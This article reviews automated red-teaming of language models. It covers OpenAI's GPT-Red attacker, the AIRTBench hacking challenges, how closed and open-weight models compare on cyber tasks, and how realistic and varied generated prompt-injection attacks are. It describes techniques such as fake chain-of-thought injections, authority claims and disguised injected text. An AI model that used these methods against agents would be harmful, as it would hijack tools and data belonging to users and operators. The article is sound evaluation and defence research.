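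Resistance to fake chain-of-thought attacks rose the most, from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the competition. One had appeared to succeed, but a person found that this was a grading mistake. Those attacks are fixed messages from 2025, though, and people who could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6 might do better.

The system card has another set of results, for known injection attacks that OpenAI ran on several generations of its models. It gives these robustness scores:

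| Model | Attacks through connected apps | Stronger attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.9% | 89.7% |

The scores in the second column rise with each generation, with a large increase at GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's post. The timing is consistent with these attackers having helped, but OpenAI was also changing other parts of its training.

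A model can also score well by refusing too much. OpenAI tested for this and says GPT-5.6's general abilities were unaffected. This is plausible because defenders in self-play had to finish the user's task to earn their full reward.

Sol showed no comparable gain against jailbreaks. In OpenAI's tests with challenging conversations, it did about as well as GPT-5.5. GPT-Red had trained less on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on text injections, and Wallace and colleagues plan to cover these areas better. Robustness therefore seems to improve mainly against the kinds of attack that the attacker trains on.

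One outside result also suggests some caution. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra more than 40% of the time within ten attempts. At OpenAI's rate of 3.32% per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 29% of the time. The tests used different tasks and attackers, so the gap doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

### Other private attackers

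GPT-Red is only part of OpenAI's automated testing. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older GPU, to search for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many different harmful requests. That is about 80 years of computing on a single A100. OpenAI used the jailbreaks it found to improve the model's safeguards, which include classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of cyber misuse. For the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports new rounds of tests with its "latest internal red-teaming attackers", so GPT-Red may already have a successor.

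Developers can avoid the refusals that outside testers run into by using helpful-only models. OpenAI did so in its self-play experiments, but it started GPT-Red from the ordinary GPT-5.5. Any tendency GPT-5.5 had to refuse to attack probably faded during training, as it did with Qwen3.5-9B in the AdvGRPO study, because refusals earn no reward.

Google's experiment with harmless goals, by Kurakin and colleagues, shows that a developer can get strong attacks from a capable general model without a training run as large as GPT-Red's.

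### The case for keeping GPT-Red private

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its public models so that criminals can't use the malicious skills it learned in training. GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5, and OpenAI could never withdraw its parameters after releasing them. Companies often keep using a model long after its successor appears, and they would have little time to replace it if GPT-Red became public.

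Keeping the model private protects its techniques less well, because Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack at about the same time, and *GPT-Red* prints examples of several attacks. OpenAI is still withholding the model's ability to write new attacks for new targets. That ability is probably more dangerous than the published examples, because finished messages often fail when an attacker reuses them on another model.

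Because GPT-Red is closed, outside researchers can't check the 84% figure or compare GPT-Red with an attacker they trained themselves on the same targets. They also can't test whether it works as well on Claude or Gemini as on OpenAI's models, which it trained against and which share much of its own training. Other developers can't use it to protect their products. People who build agents on older OpenAI models know that a very effective attacker exists, but they can't use it to find faults in their own systems.

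OpenAI also had an interest in both results, since it built both the attacker and the defender. It designed or rebuilt most of the tests, chose the graders and decided what to publish. This is no reason to dismiss the findings, and the paper is fairly open about their limits. But nobody outside the company has checked, for example, whether the graders make more mistakes with GPT-Red's attacks than with human ones, which would distort the comparison. TechRepublic likewise says independent testing is needed to learn how well the results carry over to other applications.

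OpenAI could allow some of this testing without handing over the model. An outside group could write secret scenarios and choose the targets, including models from other companies that agreed to take part. OpenAI would run GPT-Red against those targets in the scenarios, and the group would count the successes with its own program. Developers sometimes open private systems to outside testers. For example, METR, an independent evaluator, has published an account of red-teaming Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents.

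Testing GPT-Red, human experts and the best open-weight attackers on the same scenarios, with equal time and numbers of queries, would give a better estimate of GPT-Red's advantage than the competition did. OpenAI could also publish older attacks once the affected models are out of use. Researchers could then study how GPT-Red works and check the judges' verdicts, although they would learn little from old attacks about the security of newer models.

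## Closed and open-weight models on the same security challenges: AIRTBench

Only OpenAI can run GPT-Red, so models that anyone can buy or download are easier to compare. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 such models the same 70 challenges from Crucible, a site where the security company Dreadnode hosts AI hacking puzzles.

Each challenge is a capture-the-flag game, which a player wins by recovering a string of characters, the flag, hidden in a system. Most of the systems contain an AI model, such as a chatbot set up to withhold a secret or an image classifier that the player has to fool.

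In AIRTBench, the attacker model has to write code, whereas in methods like PAIR it only has to write messages. The model gets the same challenge description and starter code as human players. A notebook runs the Python it writes, and the model reads the output. It has to work out what kind of system it faces, program its own queries and change its approach when an idea fails. A run ends only when the model submits the right flag or reaches 100 steps.

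A server checks each flag, so the results don't depend on a judge. The 12 models submitted 73,182 wrong flags, some of them long invented strings, and none counted. However, a model that nearly breaks a system scores the same as one that never starts.

The scores also cover more than attacks on language models. Only 28 of the challenges involve some form of prompt injection, and 14 are data-analysis puzzles, such as finding clusters in a dataset.

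### Reach and reliability

Most models got ten runs at each challenge, or 700 in total. GPT-4.5 averaged only 5.2 runs per challenge because OpenAI began withdrawing it during the study. The table's last column, calculated from the other results, gives each model's success rate on only the challenges it solved at least once.

| Model | Access | Challenges solved at least once | Runs that succeeded | Success rate on solved challenges |
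|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 61% | 46.9% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 56% | 34.3% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | Closed | 49% | 36.9% | about 76% |
| o3-mini | Closed | 47% | 28.4% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 43% | 26.4% | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 41% | 26.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | 39% | 16.9% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 34% | 20.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 31% | 15.1% | 48% |
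| Llama 4 Scout | Open-weight | 10% | 1.0% | 10% |
| QwQ 32B | Open-weight | 3% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open-weight | 0% | 0% | – |

The share of challenges a model solves at least once is a best-of-N rate, so it grows with the number of runs. The share of successful runs is closer to what a tester would get from a single try. Llama 4 solved seven challenges, but each only once in ten runs, so with one run per challenge it would have solved fewer than one on average.

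Whether Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4.5 ranks higher depends on the measure. Gemini solved 39 challenges and GPT-4.5 solved 34, but GPT-4.5 had about half as many runs. Counting only a random five of Gemini's ten runs at each challenge, it solves about 35 on average, so most of its lead in challenges solved comes from the extra runs.

Claude's lead is more solid. It solved 43 of the 46 challenges that any model solved, so a tester who already had Claude would have gained little by adding the other 11 models. But Claude cost an average of $6.70 per run, or about $14 per success, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.13 per run, or about $0.77 per success. Gemini was a reasonable choice for easy challenges.

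### Which challenges the models could solve

The table shows the share of successful runs for five of the models, with the number of challenges of each kind in brackets.

| Kind of challenge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (20) | 62.0% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 39.0% | 2.5% |
| Prompt injection with retrieval (5) | 60.0% | 50.0% | 46.0% | 28.0% | 0% |
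| Fooling an image model (8) | 47.5% | 48.8% | 27.5% | 36.2% | 0% |
| Data analysis (14) | 33.6% | 27.6% | 20.7% | 19.3% | 0.7% |
| Model inversion (5) | 32.0% | 13.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| System exploitation (5) | 26.0% | 12.0% | 6.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Leaking a system prompt (3) | 0% | 0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 0% |

Model inversion means working out hidden information from a model's outputs, and system exploitation includes attacks on the software around a model. The paper reports an average success rate of 49% for prompt injection across all models, but this figure matches the average for only the six best models. The average for all 12 is about 31%.

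Prompt injection may also look easier than it is, because Dreadnode rated 16 of the 20 prompt injection challenges as easy. It gave that rating to only one of the five inversion challenges and one of the five exploitation challenges. Across all categories, the models succeeded in 31.7% of runs on easy challenges, 10.7% on medium ones and 1.8% on hard ones.

No model solved the other 24 challenges, though people had solved several of them. One, which asks the player to extract a system prompt, was rated easy, and 99 of the 444 people who tried it succeeded. Dawson and colleagues stress that when models did succeed, they were much faster than people, by a factor of more than 5,000 on hard challenges. That comparison is hard to take at face value, because the average human time on one hard challenge, Turtle, was 1,296 hours (54 days), which must be mostly time when the players were doing something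 else.

### Did closed models far outpace open ones?

The paper's abstract says that closed models far outpaced open ones, and names Llama 4 as the best "truly open-source model". But the paper's list of models classes DeepSeek R1 as open, and R1 solved 29 challenges, while Llama 4 solved seven. The word "truly" doesn't explain why the abstract leaves out R1, because DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which sets fewer conditions than Meta's licence for Llama 4, and a stricter definition that required public training data would exclude both models.

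The claim has to be much weaker if R1 is included. R1 succeeded in 188 of its 700 runs (26.9%), close to the 28% average of the eight closed models and ahead of four of them. The other three open-weight models, all smaller, succeeded in 11 of 2,100 runs combined. R1's success rate was therefore much closer to a typical closed model's than to those of the smaller open models.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best closed model, clearly beat DeepSeek's R1, the best open-weight model. Claude solved 15 challenges that R1 never solved, while R1 solved only one that Claude never solved, a difference too large to be chance. But R1 came out in January 2025, only a month before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's closed model o3-mini came out the same month as R1 and had a similar score.

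The abstract also credits Llama 4 with specialised ability on certain hard challenges. This claim is based on the Turtle challenge, which Llama 4 solved in six turns by presenting its attack as a request to make code more secure. Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed 30 and 41 turns. However, each model solved it in only one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

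### One harness and default settings

An agent's score depends on both the model and its harness, the code and tools that connect the model to its task. AIRTBench required models to put their code inside particular tags, and QwQ made a syntax error in 99.6% of its runs, so its score is a poor measure of how well it can attack.

Formatting errors don't explain every low score. Gemini 1.5 Pro made them in 80.7% of its runs and still solved 22 challenges, while Llama 3.3 made them in only 18.4% of its runs and solved none.

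Dawson and colleagues don't claim that their harness elicits any model's best performance. *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* illustrates how much the setup can matter. On 200 conventional hacking challenges, moving agents from an ordinary Linux system to one with over 100 security tools installed raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points. A change of that size could reorder most of the middle of the AIRTBench table.

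The models ran at their providers' default settings, with a temperature of 0.2 for the two Gemini 2.5 models and 1.0 for Claude. The lower temperature could have limited the Gemini models' performance. The notebook had internet access and nearly all the challenges were public, so a model could have remembered or looked up someone else's solution.

Refusals may also have lowered some scores. Llama 3.3's score of zero is especially hard to interpret. The model hit the challenge servers' rate limit only eight times in 700 runs, compared with 13,835 times for Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet it submitted 4,977 wrong flags. It seems to have been guessing at answers rather than probing the targets, but it is unclear from these totals whether it was unwilling to attack or didn't know how.

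### Newer automated testers

These scores are now out of date, and nobody appears to have published AIRTBench results for current models. Dreadnode's later work was on tools. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in plain language, then chooses and runs attacks from a library of more than 45. The agent had a success rate of about 85% against Llama 4 Scout in a case study that didn't compare attacking models.

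Autonomous testers have improved. In *Claudini* (2026), agents based on Claude wrote and tested new attack algorithms of the same general type as GCG. The best new algorithm had an 80% success rate against an open-weight safety model, compared with at most 50% for existing algorithms.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to study the weaknesses of coding agents. Before trying an attack, the attacking model hypothesized why it should work, and it kept only explanations that several tests confirmed. It then got one attempt at each new task. The average success rate was 47.0%, compared with 32.8% for the best rival method.

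That gap is weak evidence about attacking models because the rival methods used a different model, Qwen-3.7-Max, to discover their attacks. The rival methods were also weak baselines. Just replaying the benchmarks' published attacks succeeded about 37% of the time on average. The results also don't show whether Claude or GPT-5.5 is the better attacker, since Claude attacked only Claude Code and GPT-5.5 attacked only Codex.

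Few studies directly compare attacker models, partly because most researchers want to compare targets or methods, which is easier when the attacker stays the same. *AutoPI* (2026), for example, uses one open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, against every target, so that differences in the results reflect the targets and other researchers can repeat the tests.

Kurakin and colleagues come closest to a current comparison of closed and open-weight attackers, because they used two open-weight models as well as Google's closed ones. They found a rough link between ExploitBench scores and attack strength, which gives some reason to look at cybersecurity tests, where such comparisons are much more common.

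### Has the gap narrowed?

In conventional hacking, the gap between closed and open-weight models narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and has roughly held since. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap as the time between a closed model's release and the point when the best open-weight model matches it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The low end of the range comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, and the high end comes from simulated company networks, where an agent has to carry out a long attack by itself.

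Other estimates of the lag are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that an open-weight model released in October matched a closed one released in June on three new simulated networks.

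A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also used ExploitBench, on which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The closed models had made an unusually large jump that spring.

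Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched much of that jump, but the leading closed models have also improved. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 finished AISI's hardest simulated network. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both closed models solved Zero Energy, then AISI's hardest network, in every completed run.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to attacks on AI systems. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its July results. R1's results on AIRTBench also show that the answer depends heavily on which open-weight model a tester picks.

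For many testers, the practical gap between closed and open-weight models is probably smaller than the gap in skill, because ordinary customers don't get the versions of the closed models that AISI tested. AISI tested the GPT-6 models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it did the same with Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused nothing.

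Open-weight models can also be far cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro would have cost $0.28 at its developer's advertised price. At those prices, a tester could run DeepSeek about 45 times for the cost of one Opus run, which is an advantage when a program can confirm each success.

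## Whether generated attacks are realistic and varied

An attacker's success rate doesn't show whether a criminal could have made the same attacks, or whether a thousand successes come from many faults or from one. Both questions matter to developers who train new models on successful attacks, as OpenAI did with those from GPT-Red.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

An injection test is realistic only if a real attacker could place the text where the agent reads it. A stranger can email a company or review its products but can't normally edit its payroll file. A tester can check this by listing who can write to each place the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that allowed injections only in places an outsider might control, such as code comments, reviews and adverts. But contestants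 saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and real attackers rarely know that much. A tester can measure how much this information helps by hiding it and running the attacks again.

One test of realism is whether people who don't know the source of each message can tell generated ones from human ones. A filter for improbable text is easier to run, but it passes any fluent message, however odd. Natural wording matters less for injections that no person will read. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, examined 13 publicly disclosed injection incidents and found that many relied mainly on how the text was delivered, such as by hiding it in a web page's code.

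To test whether a successful attack on an agent would cause real harm, a program can check whether money moved or a file disappeared in a copy of the real system. The user might still notice and undo the damage, so in 34 of the competition's 41 scenarios a model judge also read the agent's final reply, mainly to check that the reply hid what had happened. For a jailbreak, somebody who knows the subject has to compare the model's answer with what a search engine would give.

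To check whether generated attacks resemble those seen in use, a tester can label both sets with the same list of techniques and compare how often each technique appears. Damianakis and Psounis sorted techniques into six classes and found that common agent benchmarks cover only two to four of them. In a contest against a defended email assistant, 69% of the sampled attacks disguised their text to get past inspection, compared with 5% of attacks in curated datasets. But only one or two of 13 real incidents involved such disguise, so contest attacks may not closely resemble criminal attacks either.

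Generated attacks can be even less realistic. *AutoPI* used the same classes to label injections by the attacker from *Climbing the Hill*, and more than 99% of the successful ones claimed some authority, while only two of the 13 incidents used any social engineering. The incident list is short, though, and developers also want to find attacks that criminals haven't tried yet.

### Measuring variety

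The most common measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The average pairwise distance between $n$ attacks is

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr),$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of attack $i$ and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way. This is easy to compute, but embeddings reflect subject and wording as well as technique. An injection about a bank transfer can be far from one about a hotel booking even if both use the same trick. Damianakis and Psounis told their embedding model to represent technique, and templates from different benchmarks with identical techniques still landed in the same cluster only 0.3% of the time. Random pairs did so 15% of the time. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) measures repeated words instead, which an attacker can avoid simply by rewording.

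Another approach is to group similar attacks and count the clusters. The count depends heavily on the settings. When Damianakis and Psounis embedded the same templates in different ways, one clustering method found two, four or 16 clusters. The count also ignores cluster size, so a cluster with one attack counts as much as a cluster with 900. *ASPIRE* (2026) accounts for size with the Gini–Simpson index, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of successes in category $k$. The index is the chance that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories.

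Developers most want to know how many distinct weaknesses the attacks exploit. Testers can't observe these weaknesses directly, so they usually count the techniques that succeeded at least once. A stricter check would be to train the target model to resist one group of attacks and then test whether another group still works.

Suppose a target has 40 weaknesses, each cluster of attacks exploits one of them, and training on three examples from a cluster is enough to fix that weakness. A new attack is equally likely to exploit any of the 40.

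| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 100 |
| Clusters | 3 (800, 150 and 50 attacks) | 30 (three or four attacks each) |
| Weaknesses fixed by training | 3 | 30 |
| Chance that a new attack finds an open weakness | 92.5% | 25% |
| Chance that two random successes are from different clusters | 34% | 98% |

The average distance hides much of this difference. If attacks are 0.3 apart within a cluster and 0.5 apart between clusters, $D$ is 0.37 for set A and 0.50 for set B. Three equal clusters 0.7 apart would score 0.57, higher than the set with thirty clusters.

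Three examples may be too few to fix a weakness in practice. If each fix took 20 examples, set A would still fix three weaknesses and set B would fix none. However, a developer can easily generate more versions of a known attack, but rewording the attacks in set A would never reveal the other 37 weaknesses.

### A larger collection that taught less

Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Help Net Security, 20 November 2026) that agents trained on a larger collection of successful injections were easier to hijack. The experiment is from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

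The researchers compared two ways of training an attacker by reinforcement learning: RL-Hammer, from Wen and colleagues, and PISmith. Each attacked two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 560 practice tasks. The researchers kept every injection that worked at any point in the attacker's training, then trained copies of the target on each collection. They trained some copies by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the user's task and ignoring the injection, and others by supervised fine-tuning to act as the original model had when there was no injection.

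The final test used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and three attacks that the copies had not trained on. One was a fixed set of injections that imitate a model's chat format. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, rewrote each injection for up to about 250 attempts. Both used Qwen3.5-4B with its refusals removed as the attacker. The last two columns of the table give the highest of the three success rates. PIPETTE, the researchers' own method, starts its attacker as a copy of the target.

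| Target | Attacker's training | Practice tasks broken | Injections collected | Success after reinforcement learning | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
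| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more injections than RL-Hammer on both targets, but in three of four comparisons the agent trained on its injections was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Only one gap is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11 for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, and even that is near the limit of what chance could produce. The other gaps are one or two tasks. Both kinds of training probably still made Qwen3-4B safer, since simple attacks had broken all 40 tasks on the untrained model.

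He and colleagues think repetition is part of the explanation. Both older methods encourage variety, but they measure it by wording or by embeddings of the whole text. Wen and colleagues had seen their attacker satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure technique instead, He and colleagues had a small model describe how each injection redirected the agent, and they reduced the descriptions to a list of up to 32 techniques. Another model then graded, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the list explained the fixed attacks in the final test. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. PISmith's stopped rising early and sometimes fell. Techniques already found still count as found, so a falling score must partly reflect how the method summarises a repetitive collection. Nobody has checked the grades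 against human judgement either.

PIPETTE's attacker earns an extra reward of $s(1-E)$, where $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure, and $E$ is how well known techniques explain the attack. An attack that repeats a known technique earns almost nothing extra. PIPETTE's data produced the most robust agent in every comparison. But PIPETTE also had the largest collections and sampled the practice tasks differently, so the results don't isolate the effect of variety. They suggest that a large collection isn't harmful in itself.

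*AutoPI* cites two studies that support the explanation. In one, adding generated injections to a model's training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. Those injections clustered on two templates. In the other study, on jailbreaks, resistance to unfamiliar attacks improved as a training set of fixed size covered more techniques.

After fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's injections, the share of ordinary tasks Llama completed also fell from 40.2% to 15.5%, so it may have resisted some attacks by doing very little, as Mistral Nemo did. With He et al.'s full method, which also changes how the defender learns, Llama completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks.

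### Does training make attackers repetitive?

Training often makes an attacker's attacks less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a small defender against each other in three runs. The attacker's success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the average distance between its attacks fell to 61–63% of the starting value. Tava compared only attacks on the same goal, so differences in subject can't have inflated the distances. In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell.

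Padmakumar and colleagues found a smaller effect. Successful attacks from their untrained Qwen3-8B were slightly more varied than those from their best trained attackers. But among the trained attackers, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied attacks.

A generative flow network (GFlowNet) trains a model to produce outputs in proportion to their reward, so an attacker model should keep using several good attacks instead of settling on the best one. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (August 2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B this way against Gemma 3 4B, then trained it further on its own successes. Its success rate rose from 8% to 79%, and the average cosine similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54 (lower means more varied).

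Ozcam and colleagues still regard the similarity as high, but argue that the attacks' high toxicity scores make up for it. That is reasonable for showing that the target can fail, but not for finding as many faults as possible. The 0.54 figure is also hard to interpret without a score for human attacks measured with the same embedding model. The team's Turkish attacks were more alike than its English ones and worked much less well on a larger Gemma model. The researchers attribute this weaker performance to the lower variety of the Turkish attacks.

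*AutoPI* involves no training. For each scenario, a model writes an injection for each of 132 sub-techniques, grouped into 34 techniques, then revises the injections that fail. The table gives results against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. PIMiner builds a library of strategies before it attacks.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken at equal cost | Techniques that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoPI*, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |
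| *AutoPI*, revising one strong injection | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |

The attacker with the highest success rate used about two thirds as many techniques as the one with the lowest. *AutoPI* has an advantage in this comparison because it writes attacks from the same list that it uses to count techniques. When the count is limited to 98 successful attacks from each attacker, *AutoPI*'s lead over PIMiner shrinks to 22.9 techniques against 20.4.

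### Human attackers in a public competition

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The researchers sorted the attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful was the fake chain-of-thought attack, which people used nearly 13,900 times, so GPT-Red may have rediscovered it rather than invented it.

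Human attackers also repeat themselves. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that each worked in at least three scenarios. The largest group had 63 versions, which together succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. In four of the five groups, a single person wrote every attack. Contestants were competing for prizes, so they had a reason to reuse whatever worked, as a trained attacker does.

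The competition had no generated attacks to compare with the human ones. OpenAI later ran GPT-Red on rebuilt scenarios, but under different conditions from the contestants'. *AutoPI* tested generated attacks on the released scenarios, and its best attacker broke 16 of 41 against Qwen3.6-35B. Contestants broke all 37 scored scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro, making about 530 attempts per scenario. Against Claude Opus 4.5, they broke 13 of the 37, making about 320 attempts per scenario. Because the targets differ, these figures don't show whether people or models attack better.

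The competition is now held regularly, so newer human attacks exist. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a new contest against agents in production, which should better show what attackers can do to real products.

### AutoRed's comparison with human prompts

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger advantage for generated attacks. The attacker, Mistral Large, received a description of a person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and wrote a question from that person's point of view. The hardest set of questions succeeded between 44% and 84% of the time against eight models, compared with between 0% and 7.67% for four sets that the paper classes as human red-teaming.

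The comparison wasn't fair to human attackers. The human sets consist mostly of plain harmful questions, which test whether a model refuses but do little to get around a refusal. Another set, which the paper counts as automated, was built from jailbreak techniques that people had designed, and it succeeded 30% of the time against GPT-4o.

Diao and colleagues also selected AutoRed's questions strictly. They trained a model to predict how many of six small target models each question would beat, and kept only those with a predicted score of five or six. In one batch of 100,000 generated questions, 373 qualified and 88,564 scored zero. In a separate test, the attacker rewrote questions that had scored zero, and the rewritten versions succeeded only 6% of the time against GPT-4o, not far above the 0–3% for the human sets. A fairer test would let skilled people write many prompts, try them on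 the same six models and submit only the best.

Some of AutoRed's successful attacks would also cause little harm. In one example, a dog owner asks for home remedies to use instead of antibiotics, and the reply suggests manuka honey and a visit to the vet. A real person might well ask this, but it is a poor test of safety. When Diao and colleagues used DeepSeek's model to judge whether the hardest questions could lead to risky replies, it flagged only 8% of them. They think the questions hide their intent well, but many may simply be harmless.

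AutoRed scores well on variety. Its hardest questions are 0.83 apart on average, compared with 0.47 for GCG's prompts. Much of that distance could come from the range of professions and subjects, since a question about satellites and one about sick dogs are far apart even if they use the same attack technique.

### Does the choice of attacker model matter?

There is very little evidence on whether some families of attacker model write more realistic or more varied attacks than others. The trained attackers that Tava, Padmakumar and colleagues, and Ozcam and colleagues measured were all Qwen models, but their scores can't be compared because the training, targets and embedding models differed.

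Diao and colleagues swapped the attacker model in one test. From a set of 50,000, Mistral Large produced 1,944 high-scoring questions, the much smaller Mistral 7B produced 4,512, and Llama 3 8B produced none, probably because of its stronger safety training. These counts measure how many usable attacks each model wrote, not how varied or realistic the attacks were.

The attack method affects variety. *AutoPI*'s two strategies used the same attacker model, yet one succeeded with 31 techniques and the other with 20. *OpenRT* (2026) gives PAIR a diversity score of 0.79 and Crescendo 0.77, while CipherChat, which puts requests into a code, scores 0.06. To find out whether the attacker model also affects variety, a tester would have to give several models the same method and targets, then compare the variety of an equal number of successful attacks from each.
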